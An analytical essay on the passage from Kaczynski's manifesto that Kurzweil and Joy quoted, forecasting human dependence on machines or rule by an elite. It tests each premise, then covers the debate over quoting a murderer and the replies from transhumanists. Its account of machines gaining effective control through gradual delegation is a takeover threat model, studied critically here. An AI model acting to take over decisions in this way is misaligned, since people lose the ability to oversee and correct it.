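# The Unabomber passage in Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us": rule by machines or by an elite

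## What the passage says and whether the argument holds

In 1995 the American terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, argued in his manifesto that if machines come to do everything better than people, most people will lose control of their future in one of two ways. In the machine case, humanity depends on the machines so heavily that it must accept whatever they decide. In the elite case, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite holds that control. The argument takes up paragraphs 172 to 174 of a text of about 35,000 words. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in a 1999 book, and the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted it again in *Wired* in April 2000.

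### Kaczynski and the manifesto

Kaczynski resigned as an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley and moved to Montana, where he built a cabin and lived without electricity or indoor plumbing. From 1978 to 1995 he sent or planted bombs meant for scientists, businessmen and others whose work enraged him. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his sixteen attacks killed three people and injured 23; the FBI counts 24 injured. Investigators called him the Unabomber because his early targets were universities and airlines.

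In June 1995 Kaczynski sent the manuscript to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and threatened to mail another bomb, "with intent to kill", unless one of them printed it. The two publishers agreed at the request of Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*. On 19 September the *Post* carried *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), signed "FC", as a separate pullout. The FBI hoped that publication would help to identify the author, and members of Kaczynski's family did recognise his way of arguing and went to the police. Agents arrested him in April 1996. He was serving a life sentence without parole when he died on 10 June 2023, aged 81. Four people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that he had killed himself, according to WHYY's *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski died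 by suicide in prison medical center* (2023).

Kaczynski's lawyers blamed the bombings on mental illness, and the prosecutors blamed them on hatred and a wish for revenge. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, studied copies of the papers the FBI took from the cabin and found little sign of delusion. He concluded that Kaczynski held a political ideology that was more against technology than for nature, and that it helps explain whom he attacked.

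### Paragraphs 171 to 179

Kaczynski (1995) was unsure whether industrial society would survive, and expected this to be decided within 40 to 100 years. In paragraph 171 he supposes that it does survive, overcomes its problems and runs smoothly, and asks what kind of system it would be.

The postulate, in paragraph 172, is that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do all things better than human beings. Vast, organised systems of machines would then presumably do all the work. People might let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight, or they might keep control.

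In paragraph 173, Kaczynski declines to guess what machines in charge would do, saying only that the human race would be at their mercy. He suggests that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had no practical choice left. This is his answer to the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over all power, since he expects neither a voluntary surrender nor a revolt of the machines. He argues that as society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people will let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running will be too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

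Paragraph 174 describes rule by an elite. The average man may still run his own car or personal computer, but a tiny elite controls the large systems, "just as it is today", except that better techniques give it more control over everyone else, and the masses are superfluous because nobody needs human work any more. A ruthless elite may exterminate them. A humane one may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after them by meeting their physical needs, finding each of them a wholesome hobby, and treating anyone who is dissatisfied as a patient.

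Kaczynski considers even this last outcome a disaster, because of a theory of human needs from much earlier in the manifesto. He argues that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort, making the effort, and reaching at least some of the goals. Most people also need autonomy, meaning that they direct the effort themselves or belong to a small group that does. He writes that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would have power, but would end up bored and demoralised, perhaps clinically depressed.

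Kaczynski thinks hobbies do not fill the gap for most people. He classes them, along with most scientific work, as surrogate activities, which people take up merely to have something to work towards. Pursuing a goal is a surrogate activity if the person would not seriously miss the goal were he to spend most of his time and energy on staying alive, in a varied and interesting way. An elite that provides everything would therefore have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, until they no longer felt the need for the power process or could work it off harmlessly. Kaczynski writes that these people might be happy, but they would not be free and would have the status of domestic animals.

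The newsletter Pessimists Archive suggests that Kaczynski "possibly borrowed" this comparison from the English writer Samuel Butler, who published an essay on the evolution of machines in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise ...* summarises Butler's idea that machines were gaining ground on people every day and would end by enslaving them. The ideas are similar, but the masters in the elite case are human rather than machines. Butler is also not among the main sources that Fleming has identified for Kaczynski's ideas. An article in UnHerd lists these as the philosopher Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

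Kurzweil and Joy both left out the paragraphs that follow the quoted passage, which makes the forecast look neater than it is. In paragraph 175 Kaczynski supposes that AI fails. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, so there is a growing surplus of less able workers, while those who keep their jobs need ever more training and have to be ever more docile. In paragraph 176 he allows for a mix of these outcomes. Machines might do most of the work of practical importance while people shine each other's shoes and drive each other around in taxis, which he finds contemptible. In paragraph 177 he admits that his scenarios do not exhaust the possibilities, but says he can think of no plausible ones that are more palatable, and that genetic engineering will in the long run transform human beings beyond recognition. In paragraph 178 he describes how far technology has already moved people from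 the conditions in which they evolved, and in 179 he concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences".

### Testing the machine case

The argument about rule by machines doesn't require anyone to be foolish or malicious, which makes it harder to dismiss than a story about rebellious robots. The argument, with its unstated steps included, is as follows.

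1. Machines come to make better decisions than people, while the problems of society grow more complex.
2. Wherever a machine's decisions bring better results, people let the machine decide.
3. People do not take back the decisions that they have handed over.
4. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make, and people could not survive switching the machines off.
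5. People who can neither make the decisions nor switch off the machines have to accept whatever the machines decide.
6. Therefore the machines are in effective control.

The opening premise is mostly a postulate, stated in paragraph 172. It is also plausible that people will delegate whenever machines do better, at least where those people have competitors. Kaczynski later argued in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) that groups that restrain their use of technology lose out to groups that do not. Moen (2019) severely criticizes the manifesto in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, but he grants that individuals and groups have an incentive to use a technology before anyone can regulate it properly.

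The word "better" raises a difficulty, however, because people have no reason to delegate unless they can tell that the results are better by their own standards. As long as they can tell, they keep one kind of control, since they can judge results they could not have produced. An airline passenger cannot fly the plane and would die if the pilot stopped flying it, yet the passenger chose the destination. Such dependence would become subjection if people also lost the ability to judge, for instance because everything they knew about the results came from the machines that produced them. Kaczynski does not argue that this would happen. He goes straight from people being unable to make the decisions to machines being in control, and much of the room for disagreement is about whether the second follows from the first.

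He explains why he thinks delegation is irreversible in paragraphs 125 to 133, well before the passage. He argues that people accept each technical advance because it looks desirable by itself, and then come to depend on it. His main example is the car. Owning one was optional at first, but became a requirement as the layout of cities changed and most people no longer lived within walking distance of work. He concludes that people can never again do without an innovation they have come to depend on, "unless it is replaced by some still more advanced innovation".

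That exception matters more than he allows. If people can replace one machine with another, they have some leverage over each machine even if they can't do without machines altogether. How much leverage they have depends on whether there are several independent machines and whether anyone can judge between them. The general claim is also too strong. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight when they retired Concorde in 2003, and they replaced it with nothing faster. But very few people depended on Concorde, so its retirement is only weak evidence against the more modest claim that societies rarely abandon a technology once daily life depends on it.

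An invented example shows how drift could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. An organisation hands ten decisions to machines, one at a time. Each transfer gains it 1 unit a year and adds 3 units to the one-off cost of switching back, because staff leave and skills lapse. Over the managers' five-year planning period, a transfer gains 5 units, so it is worthwhile even if they expect to spend 3 undoing it at the end. The same calculation justifies each later transfer. After the tenth, the organisation gains 10 units a year and would have to spend 30 to go back.

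If the machines' decisions then begin to do harm worth 12 units a year, the organisation will be 2 units a year worse off than before it delegated anything. Switching back would recover 2 units a year but cost 30, so it would take fifteen years to break even. Over the managers' five-year horizon, staying costs 10 units and leaving costs 30, so they stay. They keep using machines whose decisions they no longer want, although they never chose to give up control.

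The trap in the example is expensive but finite, and it depends on the harm being spread across all ten decisions. If only three of them cause the harm, taking those three back costs 9 units and recovers 9 a year (12 of harm avoided, less 3 of gains forgone), so the organisation breaks even within a year. It is stuck only if the ten decisions have become so entangled that it has to take them all back together, or if nobody remembers how to make them. Kaczynski needs something similar to happen to a whole society before taking decisions back would be "suicide" rather than just "costly", and he relies on growing complexity to bring it about. That could happen, but it isn't inevitable, since people could keep some decisions separate and keep some staff in practice. They would have to pay for this precaution every year, though, and the managers in the example would be tempted to save the money.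 Writers on AI risk now study slow losses of this sort as gradual disempowerment.

### Testing the elite case

Kaczynski argues much less for the elite case. In premises, it comes to this.

1. People keep control of the machines.
2. Only a few people can control large systems of machines.
3. Better techniques strengthen those few against everyone else.
4. Machines do all the work, so the few do not need the labour of the rest.
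5. People whose labour nobody needs have no other hold over those in power.
6. Therefore the few can do as they like with the rest.

The passage offers little support for the claim that control has to be narrow, beyond remarking that it is narrow today. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Kaczynski quotes a Harvard law professor's guess that perhaps 500 or 1,000 people make the important decisions in the world. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't tell us who can remove those people. In many countries, a few people run the central bank or command the army, but larger bodies appoint them, limit their powers and can dismiss them. The size of a system of machines doesn't rule out the same arrangement.

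Kaczynski replies to this in paragraph 133 that laws, institutions and customs give no permanent protection against technology, because all social arrangements break down sooner or later, while technical advances stay. But the rule of an elite is a social arrangement too, so by his reasoning it will also break down. He could answer that an elite with advanced techniques of control might make its rule last, but then he would have to explain why technology could do this for a tyranny and not for a constitution.

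The explanation, if there is one, is probably labour. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives people the power to refuse. If machines did all of that, institutions that share out control would depend on law, habit and the goodwill of whoever commanded the machines. This is the strongest part of the elite case, and writers on AI-enabled seizures of power have since developed it further. But it doesn't show that people without useful labour would have no influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid of them. But pensioners live among people whose work is still in demand, so they are a poor test of a world where nobody's is, and there is no good historical test. We can say only that institutions could spread control of the machines, and that they would have a better chance if they secured that control before human labour lost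 its value.

After Kaczynski's death, Pessimists Archive objected that the unemployment he predicted had not happened, because more people had jobs in 2023 than at any earlier time. This is evidence against paragraph 175, where he claimed that a surplus of workers was already forming. But it doesn't affect his argument about rule by an elite, which assumes machines that do all the work, and nobody had such machines in 1995 or 2023.

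The argument also needs a motive for the elite to exterminate people who have become "superfluous". Kaczynski calls the masses "a useless burden", but if machines do all the work, feeding everyone may take very little of an elite's resources, and the soft-hearted elite in his own scenario does so easily. The premises support a vaguer conclusion, that most people would live at the discretion of a few. That is bad enough, but it gives no reason to expect any particular outcome in paragraph 174. To regard the benevolent outcome as a disaster, one must also accept the theory of the power process, including its claim that goals people set for themselves are second-rate.

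### Whether paragraph 179 follows

Kaczynski's two cases formally cover every possibility, since people either keep control or do not, but his wording is looser. In the machine case, the machines make *all* their own decisions without human oversight. The opposite is that people oversee at least some of those decisions, which could mean anything from a token veto to full command. His claim that an elite would rule would have to hold across that whole range. People might also keep control in one field and lose it in another. Some technologists later proposed avoiding the choice by merging with the machines.

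A more serious problem is that the two cases undermine each other. The argument for drift does not depend on how many people hold control, because a tiny elite would face the same complex problems as a nation and have the same reason to let machines solve them. It too could drift into rule by machines. Kaczynski comes close to saying this in paragraph 163, where he writes that even the few with real power will probably have very little freedom, because the system will regulate their behaviour too. He does not develop the point. If drift is as powerful as he claims, the elite case is only a stage on the way to the machine case. To keep it as a separate outcome, he would need to explain why an elite could resist drift when a wider public could not.

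One plausible answer is that a small group can agree to forgo an advantage, while many competing firms and states cannot. The dilemma would then be a trade-off, since giving control to fewer people would protect the public against drifting into dependence on machines but expose it to the elite. This conclusion is more useful than Kaczynski's, but it depends on how well large groups can cooperate, and he was very pessimistic about that.

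Even if both cases hold, the conclusion that people should dump the system requires a comparison with life afterwards, which Kaczynski himself describes. In paragraph 167 he accepts that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, since the world cannot feed its population without advanced technology. He gives three replies. First, a bigger system would collapse more disastrously, so hastening the breakdown may reduce the extent of the disaster. Second, freedom and dignity matter more to "many of us" than a long life. Third, it is not certain that the system's survival would cause less suffering than its collapse. The first reply works only if the system was likely to collapse anyway, but both cases suppose that it survives and runs smoothly. The second is a value judgement that he makes on behalf of the people who would starve. The uncertainty in the third applies also to any claim that collapse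 would cause less suffering. Paragraph 173 makes this problem worse, because he says there that nobody can conjecture how machines in control would behave. He cannot rank an unknown outcome below mass starvation unless being at the mercy of machines is itself worse than starving.

Moen thinks that the argument depends on hidden ethical premises at this point. On his reading, Kaczynski counts the harms that technology causes but hardly counts those it prevents. Primitive man can accept the risk of disease stoically because it is nobody's fault, while modern people apparently cannot do the same with the risks that industry imposes on them. If harms are weighed this way, almost any collapse is better than almost any technological future. Moen also complains that Kaczynski gives no arguments for his claim that only two futures are possible, eradication or something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave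 New World*, and that this certainty is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's later view that no society can predict its own behaviour for long. The complaint is fair to paragraphs 174 and 177 but a little harsh on 173, which does give a mechanism, though an incomplete one.

Both cases begin with machines that do everything better than people, so a reader who accepted every step could also choose a less drastic remedy, which is to keep technology such as antibiotics and sewers but not build those machines. Kaczynski rejects this option in paragraph 121, where he claims that modern technology is a unified system whose bad parts nobody can separate from the good. His example is medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. The example shows that medicine needs a rich and technically advanced society, but not that it needs machines that outdo people at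 everything, since doctors in 1995 worked without them.

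## How Kurzweil and Joy quoted it, and the dispute over doing so

Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that computers will overtake human intelligence and that people will merge with them. He printed the passage shortly before the chapters on 2009 and beyond, under his own title, "The New Luddite Challenge", which refers to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

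Kaczynski's name comes directly below the last line of the passage, as with any epigraph. But the passage runs over a page break, so the reader does not discover the author until turning the page, as Joy (2000) points out in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Nothing in Kurzweil's comments suggests that he planned the surprise, and it may be an accident of layout.

Kurzweil printed the passage without its paragraph numbers. Its closing sentences match paragraph 174 as Moen quotes it in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, including the words "they most certainly will not be free". Joy has "they will most certainly not be free", which means the same. The cuts at either end matter more, because they leave the term "power process" undefined and omit the conclusion Kaczynski drew from his forecast, which makes the forecast easier to agree with.

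### What Kurzweil grants

Kurzweil first answers the passage with economic history. In 1870 about 12 million Americans had jobs, roughly a third of the civilian population, and by 1998 the figure was 126 million, or two thirds. Automation eliminated low-skilled jobs and created higher-skilled ones. But he concedes that jobs will eventually require more skill than any human can attain, however well educated. After that, he argues, humans can keep pace only by merging with their technology.

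These job figures, like those of Pessimists Archive, don't affect the passage's argument. Kurzweil's real answer is that humans will merge with machines. Kaczynski's postulate would then no longer hold, because there would be no separate human race for the machines to outdo. This is a weaker answer to the elite case, because somebody would have to make the enhancements and decide who gets them, and Kurzweil himself expects that not everyone will find the prospect appealing.

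Kurzweil then discusses the passage with Molly, an imagined reader who questions him throughout the book. She asks whether people have already drifted into the dependence Kaczynski describes. "We are certainly there with regard to the dependence", he replies, but not yet with regard to the machines' intelligence. He admits that he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He comments "So far, so good" after quoting paragraph 121, where Kaczynski argues that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad.

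Kurzweil and Kaczynski disagree about whether the bad parts of technology outweigh the good. Kurzweil thinks the gains are worth the risk, but he calls this a belief he cannot easily demonstrate. The gain he cares about most is expanding the human mind, which he describes as a spiritual quest. When Molly asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for that, he answers, "Yeah, basically". He considers Kaczynski's return to nature unworkable because there is too little nature left and too many people.

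This reply is candid but not very consistent. Kurzweil ends by saying that people can still shape the direction of technology. If he really accepts paragraph 121, it is hard to see how they could steer it away from the parts they don't want.

### What Joy concedes

Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. In autumn 1998 he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar, after both had spoken at a technology conference. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle, who resumed an argument with Kurzweil from earlier that day. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. The passage does not depend on who was right, since a machine could make better decisions than people without being conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his book. When Joy read it, he felt sure that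 Kurzweil was understating the dangers, and the passage troubled him most.

Joy calls Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". In June 1993 a package bomb gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, and Joy recalls feeling that he could easily be the next target. In April 1995 the bomber apparently also wrote to Gelernter, sneering at "techno-nerds", according to *FBI Releases Letter in 'Unabom' Case* (Kurtz and Schwartz, 1995).

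Joy nevertheless writes that calling Kaczynski a Luddite does not dismiss his argument, and that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". This concession is narrow, since the passage covers three of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs and "some merit" falls well short of agreement. Joy does not say which steps of the reasoning he thinks have merit.

Joy began handing Kurzweil's book to friends, letting them read the quotation, and watching them as they found out who had written it. He does not report what they thought of the argument before or after they saw the name, so the story doesn't show whether knowing the author changed their judgment. The only reply he describes is from Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about Kurzweil's merger of humans and robots. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis evidently found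 this reassuring, but Kaczynski would have taken it as a fair summary of how people drift into a position they would never have chosen.

Joy also found *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec compares people to South America's marsupials, which northern mammals almost wiped out within a few thousand years after the Isthmus of Panama joined the two continents. In a completely free market, he argues, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

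Moravec's conclusion is equally grim, but his argument is different. In the machine case, people lose control because the machines serve them so well, whereas Moravec's robots outbid them. His argument therefore doesn't support the step from dependence to subjection, which most needs support. It is closer to the elite case, where people suffer because nobody needs their work, though it doesn't require an elite. His remedy, taxation, also assumes that people still control their governments, which Kaczynski's dilemma puts in doubt.

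### How Joy leaves the dilemma

Joy reads the passage as a case of unintended consequences. He compares it to the overuse of antibiotics, which bred resistant bacteria, and to the spraying of DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. He explains that a change to a complex system cascades through many interacting parts in ways that are difficult to predict. The comparison is loose, since antibiotics began to fail, while people rely on the machines in paragraph 173 because they keep working. A ruthless elite that exterminated everyone else would also be doing so intentionally.

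The essay then turns to Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after the murder of his family and releases a plague. Joy writes, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." From here on, he treats Kaczynski less as the author of an argument than as an example of the kind of person to fear.

Joy's main subject is genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thinks they differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves, so one tiny robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activities. He fears that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, and that individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction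 through malice or by accident. He calls this the "empowerment of extreme individuals".

That is almost the reverse of the elite case, in which Kaczynski expected too few people to control the large systems of machines. Joy was afraid that too many people would control small ones. His fear is a reason to want more central control over technology, while worry about a tiny elite is a reason to want less. Joy does not discuss this conflict, and he never returns to the elite.

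Joy's own argument keeps part of the machine case. He thinks that an intelligent robot may be possible by 2030, that a robot species could soon follow, and that it might replace humanity. He also warns that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" can add up to great power and great danger. This resembles Kaczynski's account of people gradually handing decisions over to machines, though Joy is describing how people invent dangerous things.

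Joy cites two estimates to show how serious the danger is. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-confessed optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy rejects two ways out. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and those who left might take their problems with them. Defensive shields against the new technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. For instance, an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines might attack the living world it was built to protect.

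This leaves relinquishment, by which Joy means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model is the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties that followed, which banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admits that compliance would be harder to verify this time, because companies would be developing the technologies for sale and legitimate research would look much like the forbidden kind. Verification would require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, and people would have to give up some privacy and commercial secrecy. Scientists would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

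Kurzweil accepted Kaczynski's claim that people can't give up some technologies and keep the rest, and he chose to keep them all. Joy's proposal makes sense only if that claim, made in paragraph 121, is wrong, but he doesn't argue against it or list the research that ought to stop. Nor does he explain who would oversee the inspectors, although a body able to look inside every laboratory and computer network would have much of the power that the elite holds in paragraph 174.

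### Whether to quote a murderer

Kurzweil raised an objection to quoting Kaczynski through the character Molly, who is uncomfortable with a confessed murderer as a spokesman for the critics of technology. He replies that Kaczynski deserves his punishment, but that terrorism survives because it is effective. He argues that people partly dismiss a terrorist's ideas as being as crazy as his acts, but also suppose that someone who goes to such extremes must feel strongly, and that a more moderate version of his views may be legitimate. If he is right that bombs win a hearing for ideas in this way, that is an argument against quoting Kaczynski, because doing so gives the bomber a hearing.

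Kaczynski was open about wanting that hearing. In an April 1995 letter to the *New York Times*, reproduced by UpCounsel, he offered to stop the attacks in return for publication and wrote, "We want to win acceptance for certain ideas". In paragraph 96 of the text that The Washington Post (1995) printed, he states that he had to kill people to get his message before the public. In paragraph 187, he argues that the movement should first win over intelligent and thoughtful people, because they influence others, and should address them as rationally as possible and without intemperate language. Kurzweil and Joy were the kind of readers he hoped for. Kurzweil praised the manifesto as well written and quoted the political scientist James Q. Wilson on its calm and precise style.

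None of this weakens the reasoning in the passage. The passage consists of a postulate and some inferences that anyone can check, so a reader doesn't have to trust Kaczynski's honesty or rely on facts that only he could know. To that extent, Joy was right that an argument stands apart from its author. But hiding the name is less neutral than it seems. It removes a prejudice against the Unabomber but lends him someone else's reputation. A reader who comes across an unsigned page in Kurzweil's book will probably attribute it to Kurzweil or another respected futurist, and Joy's friends got the passage from Joy himself. Printing the name at the outset doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Slashdot's *A.I. and the Future*, from July 2001, opens by naming Kaczynski as the source of the forecast about dependence, then presents him alongside Steven Spielberg and Kurzweil as if the three were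 peers.

Joy discusses publication only in a footnote, where he sides with Gelernter, whom Kaczynski had nearly killed. Gelernter thought the newspapers faced a tough call in 1995. Printing the manifesto meant giving in to terrorism, but it might stop the killing, and someone might recognise the author. He wrote that he would have advised against it and was glad nobody had asked him, "I guess". His humane, undecided answer does little to support Joy's decision to reprint three paragraphs in 2000. Kaczynski was in prison by then, so reprinting them could neither save a life nor catch a killer. Joy could justify it only by the value of the argument, and he devotes very little of his long essay to that.

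The extropians, a transhumanist movement that wanted technology to extend human life and abilities, began discussing the essay on their mailing list on 13 March 2000. John Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, found the content fairly standard and was amazed only that it came from the chief scientist of Sun. He wrote that Joy had expressed "sympathy for the ideas if not the methods" of Kaczynski, although Joy had referred to a "single passage". The next day Max More (2000), the president of the Extropy Institute, who had not yet read the essay, reported that the writer Charles Platt was criticising *Wired* for publishing it. Ken Clements (2000), by contrast, had read it and expected it to be "a watershed event".

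Another subscriber, Dan Fabulich, argued that it matters which beliefs one shares with a murderer. Everyone agrees with Kaczynski that the sun will rise tomorrow, but that belief did not lead him to kill anyone, whereas the beliefs he shared with Joy were part of the cause. Hal Finney (2000) went further, writing that if humanity really is heading for destruction, as Joy thought, extremist bombings could seem completely justified. But by that reasoning nobody could warn of any great danger, and believing that disaster is coming does not imply that maiming a computer scientist will prevent it or that anyone has the right to try. Joy wanted treaties and inspections. Still, Finney and Fabulich had a point about responsibility. A writer who repeats a killer's premises should explain why the killing doesn't follow from them, and Joy condemns the killing without explaining this.

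Some academics felt the same unease and then overcame it. Michael Weinstein, a political theorist at Purdue University, at first ignored the manifesto because his discipline had taught him to distrust ideas that spread through force. After a student and a colleague urged him to read it, he called it the most profound social theory he had read in the Clinton era. The philosopher David Skrbina, who corresponded with Kaczynski for years, defends discussing him in the introduction to Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), a collection of essays and letters. He argues that even the worst prisoners have a right to free speech, and that an argument is no weaker for coming from a maximum-security cell. Both claims are reasonable, but a prisoner's right to speak does not oblige anyone else to repeat what he says.

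Moen offers a better test in *The Unabomber's Ethics*. He grants that discussing such ideas risks making violence an effective way of spreading them. But Kaczynski's ideas were already widely known, and Moen thinks the worst situation is for people to know them while nobody criticises them carefully. Criticism might also put off potential followers. There is some evidence of the risk. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, concludes that the manifesto resonated with some radical environmentalists and may have been a catalyst for later extremist acts. That finding comes from a study of the manifesto's rhetoric and concerns the whole text rather than the passage.

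Kurzweil does fairly well by Moen's standard, because he names his disagreements and gives reasons for some of them. Joy does worse, because he says the passage has merit and then changes the subject before testing it.

### The altered endorsement

Feral House later used Joy's concession to advertise Kaczynski's book *Technological Slavery*. In a note at the front, the publisher writes that "technophiles" such as Kurzweil and Joy have expressed their regard for Kaczynski's writing, and then quotes Joy at some length. The quotation differs from the essay in ways that all favour the book.

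| Joy's essay | The publisher's note |
|---|---|
| Calls Kaczynski's actions "murderous" and "criminally insane" | Omits the sentence, with no ellipsis |
| Finds merit in "this single passage" | Finds merit in "[Kaczynski's writing]" |
| "I felt compelled to confront it" | Omits the sentence, with no ellipsis |

The note has an ellipsis where Joy's text has only a semicolon and nothing is missing. The square brackets openly mark an edit, but a reader would assume that the bracketed words are equivalent to what they replace. Instead, they turn a remark about three paragraphs into praise for everything in the volume. The note also leaves out Gelernter while keeping Joy's remark that he could have been the next target, which makes the praise sound even more generous.

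Blaming Kaczynski for the note would be unfair, since he says in his preface that he has no control over how the publisher promotes the book and expects to find some of the promotion offensive. Careful critics have shortened the sentence too. Moen cuts "in this single passage" in a footnote, although he marks the cut and keeps the condemnation. Still, even though it involved a misquotation, the episode supports those who feared that quoting Kaczynski would make him respectable.

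Kaczynski's use of Joy in the foreword to *Technological Slavery* is more accurate. Kaczynski cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner to show that fearing technological progress is not eccentric, and he acknowledges that the three worry mainly about physical disaster and about machines supplanting people. But he uses them to support his claim that disaster "will certainly result" if progress continues, and he goes on to say that nobody can control or guide the technological system. Joy believed neither claim. He wrote that whether people will survive these technologies "is not yet decided", and he proposed relinquishment because he thought people could still choose.

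## What extropians and technologists answered

Most replies to Joy attacked his proposed remedy, relinquishment, and said little about the passage. But showing that the remedy would fail doesn't rebut the forecast behind it. If anything, it makes the outlook worse, because it would mean that nobody can prevent the danger, even by treaty. A few replies do bear on Kaczynski's dilemma, although they seldom mention him.

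### More's objections to relinquishment

Max More replied to Joy's essay in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argues that relinquishment is unworkable because six billion people will never agree to give up technologies that promise them wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He argues that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to the hateful and the power-hungry. He concludes that open societies should develop them faster and work on defences.

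The nuclear example is weaker than More suggests, since only about eight countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, 55 years after Hiroshima. But he is probably right that nobody could get the whole world to agree to hold back a technology. His objection to Joy is also a reason to take Kaczynski's case of rule by machines more seriously, because Kaczynski relies on the same fact. If competition stops people from holding back a technology, it also stops them from keeping for themselves the decisions that machines would make better.

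More also calls relinquishment unethical. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice now avoids an enormous loss later, but objects that the sacrifice would not be small, because billions of people suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, which he says people tolerate only because it has always happened.

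Whether delaying the new technologies is worthwhile depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. About 50 million people died in 2000, a little under 1 per cent of everyone alive. If the technologies would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to be worthwhile, counting only people already living. But Joy set no end date, and thirty years of such deaths would come to about a quarter of the world's population, close to the 30 per cent risk of extinction that he cites from Leslie. This comparison overstates the benefits of both the technologies and the delay, since no technology would end death overnight and no treaty would remove the whole risk. Max More would not accept the result as decisive, because he values knowledge and progress above mere survival. He says that relinquishment might not be the most ethical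 choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival.

### Merging with the machines

More proposes to meet the danger from intelligent machines by absorbing them. He takes the idea from companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, which adopted and built on disruptive inventions while other dominant firms tried to suppress them. People would connect their bodies to sensors, displays and computers, and build the new technologies into their organisations. He thinks that the faster they did this, the smaller the risk of a runaway technology would be. There would be no "us-versus-them situation", because the machines would become part of us.

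This does address the machine case, which depends on people and machines being separate. But in paragraph 173, people become dependent on machines by building them into their organisations. Connecting machines to bodies is a more original idea, though it leaves open whether the person or the machine inside her is in control. Suppose an implant chooses its owner's investments, then her job, then what she says in meetings, each time because its choices turn out better than hers. Whether she has gained or lost power depends on whether she can still examine and change the goals it pursues. More doesn't explain how she would keep that ability.

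He also doesn't discuss who would get the enhancements. If they were expensive at first, the rich would get them before anyone else, and might use their greater intelligence to design the next enhancements and write the rules for selling them. The result would be a stronger version of rule by an elite, since this elite would have better minds as well as better machines. Cheap enhancements would avoid that problem but create the one Kaczynski described with the car. Once most workers had implants, anyone without one would struggle to find work, and the companies that maintained the implants would have power over everyone else.

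More comes closest to an answer when he hopes that people will use technology to refine their emotions and so avoid being corrupted by power. That would protect the public only if powerful people chose to make themselves want power less.

Kaczynski replied to such proposals from prison. In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski (2016) mainly attacks Kurzweil's hopes of immortality, but he includes the transhumanists among his "techies". He grants that it will be technically feasible to keep a human body, or a human-machine hybrid, alive indefinitely, but denies that anyone will do it for most people. He argues that what he calls self-propagating systems, such as governments and corporations, act mainly to survive and spread in competition with one another. They could already feed and shelter everyone in the world, he says, but they don't, because it isn't to their advantage. He concludes that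 immortality would be for "an elite minority".

He then argues that the elite would not last either. The systems would keep people only while they were more useful than machines for the resources they consumed, and people need food, housing, education and a lot of sleep. Hybrids would likewise keep their biological parts only until artificial ones were more useful for the resources they consumed. In the meantime, competition would eliminate love, compassion and the desire for freedom, because these make hybrids less useful.

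Kaczynski also answers the example of pensioners, who keep their influence although they do little paid work. He says organisations look after useless people because they still need the useful majority, who feel compassion and would resent any system that planned to throw them "on the trash-heap" when they grew old. In his view, organisations would no longer have this reason once everyone was useless.

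In the passage, Kaczynski left unclear whether an elite could keep control, but here he says it could not. He also changes the argument so that people now lose out because machines are cheaper, as in Moravec's forecast.

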